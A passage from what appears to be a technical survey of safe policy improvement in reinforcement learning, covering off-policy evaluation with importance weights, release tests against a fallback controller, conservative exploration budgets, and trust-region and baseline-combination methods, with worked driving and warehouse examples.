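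Importance sampling needs no model of the environment, because the transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel. It also works when the log omits part of the state, such as whether the road is wet, if both policies act only on what the log records. But roads must be wet as often after release as they were when the log was recorded. Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantee is only approximate if conditions change.

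The weights become extreme quickly. Suppose the baseline picks each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the candidate picks the first with probability 0.9. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.8 if the logged action is the first and by 0.2 if it is the second. An episode with the first action at every step has a weight of $1.8^{10}\approx 357$ after 10 steps and about $3\times 10^{25}$ after 100 steps (ten seconds of driving).

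The average weight is still exactly 1, so these large values must be rare. Only one ten-step episode in 1,024 has the weight of 357, and an episode with five of each action has a weight of 0.006. The standard deviation of the ten-step weight is about 12. If every episode returned 1, an estimate of that return from 1,000 logged episodes would have a standard error of 0.37. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the amount of data needed for such tests grows exponentially with episode length.

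Small changes are much easier to test. If the candidate picks the first action with probability 0.55 instead of 0.9, the standard deviation of the weight after 100 steps is only 1.3. Mixing the original candidate with the baseline at $\alpha = 1/8$ gives this policy, so limiting $\alpha$ makes the test more informative and reduces overfitting.

The floor is usually an estimate too. Thomas and colleagues used the initial policy's measured performance, and Cho and colleagues point out that the procedure ignores the uncertainty in that measurement. The engineer can instead estimate the gain directly from the same log. If $G$ is an episode's return, $wG$ estimates the candidate's return and $G$ estimates the baseline's, so the engineer can average $(w-1)G$ and test whether the result is above zero. Episodes in which both policies would have acted identically add no noise to this average.

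### Estimators with less variance

Four alternatives reduce the variance of the estimate. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, compare what they require:

- **Per-decision importance sampling** weights each reward only by the actions up to that point, since later actions can't have affected it. It remains unbiased, but late rewards still have extreme weights.
- **Weighted importance sampling** divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. It is biased towards the baseline's return. With a single episode the weight cancels, and every candidate gets the return that the baseline earned. The bias disappears as the log grows.
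- **Model-based estimation** learns a model from the log and simulates the candidate in it. The variance can be much lower, but the model has to guess what happens after actions that the log lacks. If the true dynamics are outside the class of models considered, more data will not remove the error.
- **Doubly robust estimation** starts from a model's prediction and uses importance weights only to correct its errors.

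For a single decision, the doubly robust estimate is

$$\hat q(s,\pi) + w\,\big(G-\hat q(s,a)\big),$$

where $\hat q(s,a)$ is the predicted return of the recorded action and $\hat q(s,\pi)$ is the average prediction over the candidate's actions. Suppose these are 70 and 71, the recorded return is 72 and the weight is 1.8. The estimate is $71 + 1.8\times 2 = 74.6$, whereas ordinary importance sampling gives 129.6. With known baseline probabilities, the average is correct even if the model is wrong. Over many steps, however, large weights multiply the model's errors, so a poor model brings the high variance back.

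Hanna and colleagues found that the model-based and weighted doubly robust methods needed far less data than importance sampling on two test problems. They also derived a limit on the model's bias, but it is too loose to subtract from the bound in practice, so an engineer who relies on a model alone has no practical way to adjust the bound for the model's errors.

### When the fallback is deterministic

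*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that evaluating one policy requires less data than finding the best one, because the log only has to cover what that policy does. The log of a deterministic controller, such as the car-following formula, does not meet even this requirement if the candidate ever departs from the formula.

Suppose the candidate takes the formula's action with probability 0.9 at each step. Every ten-step episode in the log then has a weight of $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$. If the formula's average return is 80, ordinary importance sampling estimates the candidate's return at 28, regardless of the returns its other actions would produce. The candidate fails the test, which is safe but uninformative. If returns were negative, the same error would make the candidate look better than the baseline, which is one reason to rescale returns to between 0 and 1, as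 Thomas and colleagues do.

Weighted importance sampling is more dangerous here. All the weights are equal, so they cancel and the estimate is exactly 80. A candidate that drove into the car ahead whenever it departed from the formula would appear to match the baseline. An engineer can catch this by checking the average weight, which should be about 1 but is 0.35 here.

As with SPIBB, the most direct remedy is to randomise the baseline while collecting data. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that if nothing is known about the future candidate, choosing actions uniformly at random minimises the worst-case error. That would be unsafe in a car, but an engineer who roughly knows what the candidate will do can concentrate the randomisation on the actions it is likely to take. Those actions can't be too rare, because if the baseline tries an alternative 1% of the time,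 each step at which a deterministic candidate takes that alternative multiplies the weight by 100.

Even when a controller does not randomise its actions, they can be compared using data from near the points where it switches between them. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses this kind of data. For example, a lane-change rule with a threshold of 0.2 m/s² acts differently at incentives of 0.19 and 0.21 m/s², although the traffic is nearly the same. Comparing outcomes just below and just above the threshold shows what a lane change is worth there, but not far from it.

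To go further, the engineer has to assume a limit on how fast outcomes can change, as *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (2022) does. Suppose that changing lanes returns 82 at the threshold, staying in lane returns 80 everywhere below it, and the return from changing lanes varies by at most 10 for each 1 m/s² of incentive. At an incentive of 0.1 m/s², changing lanes must return at least 81, so lowering the threshold that far is safe. At −0.1 m/s², it could return as little as 79, so the existing rule stays. The engineer can't use the log to check the figure of 10 below the threshold, because the car never changed lanes there.

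*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of worst-case reasoning to a deterministic risk score that judges consult when deciding whether to release people before trial. The data covered 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin. With a low weight on new violent crimes, the method could safely classify more people as lower risk, but with a high weight it kept the existing score. It left the overall bail recommendation unchanged because the data were too noisy.

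Another option is to borrow data from places with different policies, such as other hospitals, as *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) does. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses randomness in how users click on ranked results, but a car-following log has no obvious equivalent. If none of these options fits, the engineer needs a simulator or supervised trial runs.

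### How often each test passes a worse policy

Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to turn the weighted returns into a lower bound. The strictest is a concentration inequality. It cuts every weighted return above a limit $c$ down to $c$, which can only lower the average if returns are non-negative, and uses the bound

$$\bar X_c - s_c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

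where $\bar X_c$ and $s_c$ are the mean and standard deviation after the cut. A twentieth of the test data is used to choose $c$.

In the ten-step example, with returns between 0 and 1, 1,000 episodes and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is 3.1 if $c = 357$, so the bound is useless. With $c = 10$ the term is only 0.09, but this lower $c$ removes most of the information about the candidate. If the candidate's return were always 1, its expected estimate would be 0.37.

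The second method, Student's t-test, assumes that the average is normally distributed. The third, the bootstrap, draws 2,000 new samples from the data with replacement, computes the average of each and takes a low percentile of these averages. Thomas and colleagues used a version (BCa) that also corrects for skew.

Each method's 95% lower bound was tested on data with a long upper tail, like that of importance-weighted returns. An error means the bound was above the true mean.

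| Method | Errors in 100,000 trials per sample size | Episodes needed to improve on Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | None | 900, or 400 with cross-validation |
| t-test | Below 5% for small samples, approaching 5% for large ones | Between the other two |
| Bootstrap | About 5% at every size | As few as 50 |

In repeated runs of the whole procedure, fewer than 0.6% of the policies that passed on Mountain Car were worse than the floor, even though the procedure reused old test data. There were no such errors on a small grid or on a digital marketing problem, though the marketing result comes from only ten trials. The initial policies in these problems left plenty of room for improvement, so a search would rarely propose a worse one. The simulation by Cho and colleagues is a harder test of safety because no policy could beat the baseline, and the t-test passed it too.

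Neither set of experiments covers rare crashes, which produce a long *lower* tail. In the earlier crash example, the fallback always returned 100 and the new policy returned 112, or −1,000 if it crashed. If 1.5% of episodes end in a crash, the new policy's true mean is about 95, but it has a 22% chance of completing 100 trial runs without crashing. The t-test and the bootstrap then give a lower bound of 112, so a nominal 5% test passes the worse policy 22% of the time. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality would reject it, but would also require about 13,000 crash-free episodes to pass a policy that never crashed.

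Strict bounds often miss real improvements. Cho and colleagues studied threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff. In their experiments the concentration test never found an improvement, although at least half of the candidates were better than the baseline. Their own tests, which estimate the difference between the policies with a doubly robust method, passed more than twice as many policies as the t-test on two synthetic problems at $\delta = 0.05$. They passed only 50% more on data from a French job-counselling experiment, because the outcomes there were harder to predict.

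### Newer confidence intervals

*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to make better use of small logs. The method estimates a model from the log, simulates many new logs by running the baseline in that model, and estimates the candidate's performance from each one. The spread of these estimates gives the confidence interval. Because the method needs only individual transitions to fit the model, it can also use fragments of episodes.

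They proved that the intervals reach the intended coverage as the log grows, if the baseline has a positive probability of taking every action the candidate might take. This condition again excludes logs from a deterministic baseline. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true return in a grid where the agent can fall off a cliff. Each figure comes from 100 repetitions.

| Episodes in the log | Model-based bootstrap | Resampling whole episodes |
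|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 93% |
| 100 | 86% | 99% |
| 200 | 88% | 94% |
| 500 | 95% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 94% |

At 50 episodes the new method's intervals were narrower but still averaged 687 units wide, in a task where the penalty for a fall is 50. A release test uses only the lower end of the interval, so an interval that misses the true return would not always lead to the release of a bad policy. Even so, resampling whole episodes seems safer for small logs. The new method did better on a simpler two-state problem. At 100 episodes, its intervals covered the true return 93% of the time, compared with 92% for resampling, and were 11% narrower.

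Simpler methods can fail badly. Resampling individual steps ignores the dependence between steps in the same episode, and with 50 episodes on the cliff problem it gave intervals 2,370 units wide. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) found that training several models on the same data and measuring their disagreement gave poor intervals.

### Letting the learner abstain

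A candidate can fail the test because it changes decisions for which there is little evidence. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) let the learner abstain in those cases and use the baseline's decision instead. Their method covers a single choice between two actions, such as whether to give a treatment.

The learner uses half of the training data to find the policy with the highest estimated value and all policies that are nearly as good. For each of these, it constructs a version that abstains wherever the policy disagrees with the best one. It then picks the best version on the other half, counting each abstention as a random choice between the two actions plus a small bonus $p$. A larger bonus leads to more abstentions.

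With probability at least $1-\delta$, the value of the result, including bonuses, falls short of the best policy in the class by at most a constant times

$$\frac{d\ln(n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{p\,n\,\kappa^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of cases, $d$ measures the complexity of the class, and $\kappa$ is the smallest probability with which the log contains either action. The shortfall shrinks roughly as $1/n$, where ordinary policy learning generally achieves $1/\sqrt n$. But the theorem compares abstaining with a coin flip, not with the baseline, so it doesn't show that the combined policy is safe.

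The safety comes from testing on held-out data. Sawarni and colleagues train one policy for each of five bonuses between 0 and 0.2, use the baseline's decision wherever a policy abstains, and release the first policy whose estimated gain over the baseline has a lower bound above zero. To keep the total error at 5%, they run each of the five tests at 1%, which requires about twice as much data as a single test at 5% for the same margin.

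In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method released a worse policy at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 or more cases, it improved on the baseline more often, and by more on average, than either the concentration test or the t-test of Thomas and colleagues. With 500 cases or fewer, the method did better when it skipped abstention and tested only the policy with the highest estimated value. In the simulated logs, each of the two actions had a probability of at least 0.1 in every case, a condition that a deterministic fallback would not meet.

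## Improving a controller while it is in use

The log of a deterministic fallback contains no evidence about actions the fallback didn't take, so someone eventually has to try other actions on the real system. To limit the damage from these trials, the learner can keep a running budget of earlier rewards and try something new only when the budget covers the worst outcome. Or it can change the policy in steps too small for any one of them to do much harm.

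### A running budget

In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) studied a repeated choice between options that have no effect on later choices, which is known as a multi-armed bandit. Their example is a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. One option is the baseline, with a known average reward $\mu_0$. If $\mu_{(s)}$ is the average reward of the option chosen at step $s$, the budget after $t$ steps is

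$$Z_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{(s)}-(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t,$$

and it must never be negative.

With $\mu_0 = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, each baseline step earns 0.6 when the constraint requires only 0.57, so it adds 0.03 to the budget. An untested option might earn nothing, which would reduce the budget by 0.57. The learner therefore has to take $0.57/0.03 = 19$ baseline steps before it can try one.

The algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats four steps:

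1. Compute a confidence interval for each option's average reward.
2. Propose the option whose interval has the highest upper end. This is the standard UCB rule, and it favours options that look good or have few trials.
3. Compute a pessimistic budget from the lower ends of the intervals, for every choice so far and for the proposed one.
4. Take the proposed option if this budget is not negative. Otherwise take the baseline.

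Step 3 always uses the latest intervals, so an option's past trials count for more once it has a good record. Building that record can take a long time if rewards are noisy. Suppose there are four alternatives, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With the simpler of Wu and colleagues' two intervals, the lower end of the interval for an option that averages 0.7 stays at zero for about its first 70 trials. Those trials require about 1,300 baseline steps. After about 3,400 trials the lower end reaches 0.57, and the option no longer uses up any budget.

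The price of the constraint is extra regret, which is the reward lost compared with always taking the best option. With probability at least $1-\delta$, Conservative UCB meets the constraint at every step, and its regret after $n$ steps with $K$ alternatives is at most of order

$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows logarithmically with $n$. Ordinary UCB has only the first term. Halving $\alpha$ doubles the second term, but over a long period the first one dominates.

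A simpler method would build up the whole budget first and then learn without restriction. If unrestricted learning could lose 300 units over the planned period, this method would have to take the baseline action for the first $300/0.03 = 10{,}000$ steps. Its worst-case regret is larger than ordinary UCB's by a factor of order $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 33 here. Wu and colleagues also proved that every algorithm that meets the constraint has regret of at least order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ on some problem, so the extra term is unavoidable apart from its logarithmic factor. This lower bound holds even if the constraint applies only at the final step.

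The learner doesn't need $\mu_0$ in advance, because it can use the upper end of a confidence interval for the baseline instead, and the regret has the same order. The regret bound is larger when rewards can change arbitrarily over time. Wu and colleagues' best bound for that case contains $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, which is about 1,100 in the example.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to choices that depend on the situation, such as which page to show a particular visitor. In this setting, the constraint reduces total reward less if the baseline is close to optimal, because baseline steps then lose little. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) includes a variant that checks the budget only at set checkpoints. In its experiments, the budget could go negative between checkpoints, so it doesn't suit a company that needs the money every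 day.

### When actions have lasting effects

In a bandit, going back to the baseline always adds to the budget, but in a system with states it may not. A stock controller that has let a warehouse run empty can return to the baseline's ordering rule, but the rule now has to start from an empty warehouse, a state it might never have reached by itself.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, first needed a constraint that a learner could check. They chose to compare the expected total reward of the sequence of policies the learner has used with what the baseline would have earned from the same starting state. They rejected comparing actual rewards, because even the optimal policy can fall behind through bad luck, and comparing long-run averages, because those ignore what happens before a policy settles down.

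The CUCRL2 algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and rewards with confidence intervals. It plans a policy for the most favourable model within those intervals, then evaluates the policy in the least favourable one. It adds up these pessimistic values for every policy used so far, subtracting for each the largest loss of reward that a bad starting state could cause. If the total stays high enough, the new policy runs for the next stretch; otherwise, the baseline runs.

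With high probability, the constraint holds at every step and the regret after $T$ steps is of order $\sqrt T$, as it is without the constraint. The number of baseline steps can also grow as $\sqrt T$, which is much faster than in a bandit. If the system instead runs in episodes of fixed length and resets after each one, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

The version without resets assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state. That may be reasonable for a warehouse, but not for a car, because no policy can drive a wrecked car back onto the road. The theorem also assumes that the engineer knows the baseline's long-run average reward and how much it depends on the starting state. Garcelon and colleagues describe a method that doesn't need this knowledge, but they call it very pessimistic.

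CUCRL2 was tested on a warehouse with room for six items, and the results were averaged over 100 runs of 70,000 steps. The baseline earned 0.565 per step and the optimal policy 0.603. CUCRL2 met the constraint at every value of $\alpha$ tested, while the unconstrained learner often violated it in the first 15,000 steps, especially when $\alpha$ was small. In the experiment, CUCRL2 re-evaluated old policies with new data, which makes the tally more accurate, but the regret proof doesn't cover this re-evaluation.

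### A limit within every episode

A cumulative budget allows a very bad episode after many good ones. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, rule this out with a limit that applies at every step of every episode. They distinguish the reward, which the learner tries to increase, from a cost, which it must keep down. In a data centre, for example, the reward could be energy efficiency and the cost could measure overheating, with a long-established cooling rule as the fallback. If $C_h$ is the total cost after $h$ steps, the requirement is

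$$C_h(\pi)\le(1+\lambda)\,C_h(b)+h\beta,$$

where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set how much extra cost is acceptable. This has to hold for every possible sequence of random disturbances, so there is no failure probability.

The learner does not observe the cost the fallback would have incurred in the same episode, so Yang and colleagues assume known limits on how sharply the cost, the dynamics and the fallback's action can change as their inputs change. They also assume a limit on how far apart two runs of the fallback can get when they start from slightly different states. These limits give a factor $\Gamma$ that bounds the extra cost over the rest of the episode per unit of difference between an action and the fallback's.

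At each step, the method takes the learned action if $\Gamma$ times its distance from the fallback's action is within an allowance. Otherwise, it takes the action closest to the learned one that meets this limit. Suppose the allowance grows by 0.1 per step and $\Gamma = 2$. The first action can differ from the fallback's by up to 0.05. If it differs by only 0.02, it uses 0.04 of the allowance and the remaining 0.06 carries over, so the second action can differ by up to 0.08. The allowance can grow faster if the costs observed so far leave more room.

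How far the learned controller's actions can differ from the fallback's depends on how quickly the fallback shrinks differences between runs. Suppose the cost, the dynamics and the fallback's action each change by at most one unit per unit of change in their inputs. If the fallback shrinks any difference between two runs by 10% per step, $\Gamma$ is at most 21. If it doesn't shrink them, $\Gamma$ is about 200 with 100 steps to go, and the first action can differ from the fallback's by only 0.0005.

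In a simulation of scheduling computing jobs to reduce carbon emissions, the method never violated the constraint, while ordinary and constrained reinforcement learning both did. But if the best actions are far from the fallback's, part of the gap to the optimal policy will remain however long the learner trains. The guarantee also covers only the cost, so the reward could fall below the fallback's, and it fails if the engineer underestimates one of the limits. For a car, there may be no finite limit, because a collision makes the cost jump.

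### Conservative policy iteration

The alternative to a budget is to change the policy gradually. Kakade and Langford proposed conservative policy iteration, in which the new policy follows a candidate $\pi'$ with a small probability $\eta$ at each step and the current policy $\pi$ otherwise:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta)\,\pi+\eta\,\pi'.$$

Their earlier bound on a full replacement is the case $\eta = 1$ of

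$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\left(\bar A-\frac{2\eta\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\eta)}\right).$$

As before, $\bar A$ is the candidate's average advantage over the states that the current policy visits, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest magnitude of its expected advantage in any state. The proof starts from the performance-difference identity. Until the candidate first acts, the system is in states that the current policy would have visited, so $\bar A$ applies. After that, the system may be in any state, and the candidate's advantage could be as low as $-\varepsilon$. When $\eta$ is small, this possible loss is small relative to the gain, so any candidate with a positive $\bar A$ gives an improvement if $\eta$ is small enough.

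In the car example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, suppose $\bar A = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. The bound allows a loss of 148 units for a full replacement, more than the whole range of returns. It guarantees an improvement only if $\eta$ is below 0.34%. The best choice is about 0.16%, which guarantees a gain of 0.036 units. If the engineer knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, Kakade and Langford's formula sets $\eta$ at 0.00125% and guarantees a gain of 0.0003 units.

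The full algorithm repeats three steps: it finds a candidate, estimates $\bar A$, and mixes the candidate into the current controller. It stops when $\bar A$ is too small to distinguish from zero. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every update improves the controller. If the tolerance for estimating $\bar A$ is 1% of its largest possible value, the algorithm may take up to 720,000 rounds.

To estimate $\bar A$, the algorithm restarts the system in a range of states and takes a random action there, which is fine in a simulator but not on a road. The guarantee also excludes the reward lost in these trials. The improvement is an average over the restart states, and Kakade and Langford note that an update can't always improve both this average and the return from the system's normal starting states.

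### What trust-region methods leave out

Most modern algorithms adjust the parameters of a single neural network and limit how far its action probabilities can move in one update. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced the best-known method of this kind, TRPO. It is based on a bound that *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates as

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ L_\pi(\pi_{\text{new}})-C\,\max_s D_{\text{KL}}(s).$$

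$L_\pi$ predicts the new policy's return from advantages in the states that the old policy visits. $D_{\text{KL}}(s)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the action probabilities in state $s$ have changed. If the policy doesn't change, the right-hand side equals the old policy's return, so a policy that maximises the right-hand side can't be worse than the old one.

TRPO doesn't maximise this lower bound, because the theoretical value of $C$ makes the steps very small. It puts a fixed limit on the divergence instead and maximises $L_\pi$ within that limit. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) points out that this produces the largest step the limit allows, whereas the theory favours the smallest.

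TRPO also limits the average divergence over states, whereas the theorem uses the maximum. Suppose a new policy is identical to the old one in 999 of 1,000 equally common states and has a divergence of 5 in the remaining state. The average is 0.005, which satisfies a limit of 0.01, but the state where the policy changed could be the one just before a crash.

The advantages are also estimates. Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable Critics* that the guarantees of conservative policy iteration and TRPO require accurate values for every state-action pair, which function approximation can't realistically provide.

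*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, the popular successor to TRPO. PPO stops rewarding the policy for moving the ratio of new to old action probabilities outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. The ratio can still leave the range, for instance when an update takes too large a step. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) explains that the gradient for that action may then be zero, so nothing pulls the ratio back.

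These methods still work well in practice. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports that trust-region steps usually improve the policy, and proves a limit on how much worse each step can make it. The limit depends on the size of the trust region. *Mirror Learning* (2022) credits PPO with stable training on many tasks, even though PPO fails to limit the size of its updates. But an update isn't safe just because PPO produced it, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns.

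### Deep SPI

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) derives guarantees for a stricter limit. For a constant $C$ between 1 and 2, the new probability of every action in every state must be between $2-C$ and $C$ times the old one. With $C = 1.2$, one update can change a probability of 0.5 to anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes at least 22 updates. A probability of zero stays at zero, so a deterministic fallback could never change.

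Delgrange and colleagues prove that the policy improves steadily and converges to the optimum if each update maximises the average advantage within the limit. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the advantages are exact, and that the first policy has a nonzero probability of taking each action.

The other guarantees are for a learner that relies on a world model, a learned simulator that predicts rewards and next states. Like value estimates learned from a log, its predictions can be far too optimistic about states the current policy seldom visits. The limit lets the new policy raise the probability of each action only slightly, so it can't suddenly spend much of its time in those states.

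Let $L_R$ and $L_P$ be the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states, measured on the current policy's own experience. If no action's probability rises by more than a factor $D$, and $D < 1/\gamma$, then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi_{\text{new}})-\hat J(\pi)-\zeta,$$

$$\zeta=H\Big(\frac{L_R}{\gamma}+K_V L_P\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{1/D-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

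Here $\hat J$ is the return in the model, $H$ is the average episode length, and $K_V$ limits how sharply the value can change between nearby states of the model. A change to the controller that raises $\hat J$ by more than $\zeta$ therefore also raises the real return.

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the condition on $D$ limits the rise in any probability to about 1% per update, while PPO typically allows 10% or 20%. With $D = 1.005$ and episodes of 100 steps, the combined prediction error (the first bracket) must be below about 0.00003 for $\zeta$ to fall to one unit of return.

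The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, replaces the strict limit with PPO's clipping. It also subtracts the model's prediction errors from the advantage before clipping, so that training the model is less likely to push the policy outside the range. The theorem assumes that the network's internal representation of states stays fixed during an update, but DeepSPI changes the representation and the policy together.

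In a small maze, PPO's network represented two similar-looking cells as the same state, although they needed different actions, and its return was about 4.8. DeepSPI represented them as different states and achieved a return of about 8. Delgrange and colleagues also tested DeepSPI on 57 Atari games in which the previous action was repeated at random 30% of the time. It scored higher overall than PPO and DeepMDP, which trains a similar world model without the clipping.

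These scores show that DeepSPI learns well, but they do not measure how often an update made the policy worse. The closest test of the world-model theorem used DreamSPI, a variant that trained its policy on trajectories generated by the model. DreamSPI made progress in several games, but its median score was lower than those of the other methods.

### Enlarging a set of safe policies

Another gradual approach is to keep a set of policies known to be safe and enlarge it as data come in. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts with a rough model of the dynamics and a bound on its error, then draws many random versions of the dynamics from the model. A policy counts as safe if, in every version, its expected cost per episode is below a fixed limit minus a margin.

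Suppose the limit is 10, the margin is 1, and a fast driving policy has expected costs of 4, 7 and 12 under three versions of the dynamics. The policy is excluded because its cost in the third version is over the limit. The learner then drives more cautiously for a few episodes, and the new data narrow the range of plausible dynamics. The method adjusts the third version to fit within that range. If the policy's cost there drops to 8.5, which is below the limit even with the margin added, the policy joins the safe set.

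In each episode, the learner considers the safe policies that pass through enough uncertain regions to be informative, and runs the one with the highest predicted reward. Learning stops when no safe policy is informative enough. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy used meets the cost limit, and the final one is close to the best that the learner could reach through a continuous series of safe policies. The need for a continuous series can exclude good policies. For example, staying behind a lorry and overtaking it briskly may both be safe, but if every policy in between leaves the car in the oncoming lane for too long, the learner will never get from one to the other.

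The theorem assumes at least one initial policy that is safe in every version the prior model allows, and a cautious fallback could be that policy. The number of samples it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each variable adds 3 to the exponent and $\delta = 0.05$, three variables require about 24,000 samples and six require about 200 million. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

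Their method kept to the cost limit throughout training on two simulated balancing tasks, while a version that checked only the average model violated it. They also ran it on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around an obstacle, making 60 decisions per second. Starting from a policy trained on recorded driving, the car earned more reward and stayed within its limit on collision energy, on average over three runs. This version used an ensemble of neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

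### Small losses that add up

Conservative policy iteration, trust-region methods and Deep SPI all compare a new policy with the one just before it. If the fallback's return is 80 and each update may lose up to 0.5, the return could fall to 60 after 40 updates, even though every update stayed within this limit. The failure probabilities also add up, as they do over repeated release tests.

The engineer can prevent this by also comparing every new policy with the original fallback. If a policy can go into use only when the lower bound on its return is at least 79.5, the loss relative to the fallback stays within 0.5 after any number of updates. The engineer still has to divide the failure probability among the updates. This rule alone would let the return fall to 79.5 after it had climbed to 90, so it makes sense to keep the comparison with the previous policy too.

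The fallback's return should stay fixed as the reference. Keeping each update close to the fallback's *actions* would hold back improvement and could invalidate the step-by-step proof. *Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region* (2022) notes that the proof requires the policy to stay close to the one that collected the data, and that the guarantee may fail if the policy is kept close to an arbitrary other one instead.

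The running budgets of Wu and Garcelon and their colleagues already have a fixed reference, because they always compare total reward with the baseline's. Vignola and colleagues' cost limit is fixed too. If an engineer defined cost as lost reward and set the limit slightly above the fallback's own cost, their safety guarantee would become a guarantee of performing nearly as well as the fallback.

Eshwar and colleagues use the first set of value estimates as a lower limit on the value of every later policy. At each round, their method picks new estimates that are nowhere lower than the old ones. No estimate may exceed the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for what follows, which makes every estimate a lower bound on the true value. A later policy can still be worse than the one before it. If the first estimates are the fallback's exact action values, every later policy is at least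 as good as the fallback in every state.

Checking these conditions exactly requires the true transition probabilities for every state and action. The practical version replaces the conditions with penalties calculated from sampled data. In tests on simple simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, its estimates stayed below the true returns.

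## Choosing or correcting the fallback's action in each state

The methods so far replace the fallback with a new policy, either all at once or in small steps. An engineer can also keep the fallback inside the final controller. One design computes the fallback's action and the learned policy's action at every step and takes whichever has the higher estimated value. The other, a residual policy, adds a learned correction to the fallback's action.

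### Taking the better of two actions

Let $g$ be the learned policy. In state $s$, the combined controller $\pi$ takes $g(s)$ if $Q_b(s,g(s)) > Q_b(s,b(s))$, and $b(s)$ otherwise. If these are the fallback's true action values, $\pi$ cannot do worse than the fallback from any state. For a deterministic fallback, $Q_b(s,b(s)) = V_b(s)$, so the advantage of the chosen action is

$$A_b(s,\pi(s)) = \max\{0,\ A_b(s,g(s))\} \ge 0.$$

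The policy improvement theorem then gives $V_\pi(s)\ge V_b(s)$ for every $s$. This holds for any learned policy $g$, even one that acts at random, because the comparison rejects its bad actions.

The comparison can also reject good plans, because requiring a non-negative advantage in every state is stricter than necessary. For example, pulling out to overtake a lorry gains nothing if the fallback steers back at the next step, so the controller never starts to overtake. The controller is guaranteed to do at least as well as the fallback, but it may do worse than $g$.

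Using the combined controller's own action values avoids this problem. Each state offers only two actions, and a controller that always takes the better one under its own true values chooses between them in the best possible way, so it is at least as good as both $b$ and $g$. But this holds only once training has converged, because until then the values describe a controller that is still changing.

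### Several baselines

A company may have more than one working controller, such as one planner for motorways and another for towns. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, extended the proof to $K$ baselines with values $V_1,\dots,V_K$. They aim to match the highest of these values in every state, $f(s)=\max_k V_k(s)$.

The telescoping sum behind the performance-difference identity works for any bounded function, so

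$$V_\pi(s_0)-f(s_0)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma f(s_{t+1})-f(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

If the expected value of the inner bracket is never negative, $\pi$ is at least as good as every baseline in every state.

Two rules meet this condition. Max-following takes the action of whichever baseline has the highest value in the current state. If that is baseline $k$, the expected value of $r+\gamma f(s')$ is at least that of $r+\gamma V_k(s')$, which equals $V_k(s)=f(s)$. Max-aggregation takes the action with the highest expected $r+\gamma f(s')$, so this expected value is at least as large as under max-following. Cheng and colleagues use fixed-length episodes without discounting, but the argument is the same.

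Max-following and max-aggregation can behave very differently. Suppose a trip has ten kilometres of motorway followed by ten in town, with no discounting. Planner A earns a reward of 5 per kilometre on the motorway and 2 in town, and planner B does the reverse, so each earns 70 over the trip. After the first kilometre, B has the higher remaining value (68 against 65). Max-following therefore uses B for the rest of the motorway and earns 70 or 73 in total, depending on how it breaks the initial tie. Max-aggregation also counts the reward for the next kilometre, so it uses A on the motorway and B in town and earns 100. Cheng and colleagues also give a problem in which max-following does better.

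Both rules need the true values of all the baselines. If each estimated value is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, max-aggregation can fall short of $f$ by up to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The maximum also favours any baseline whose value is overestimated.

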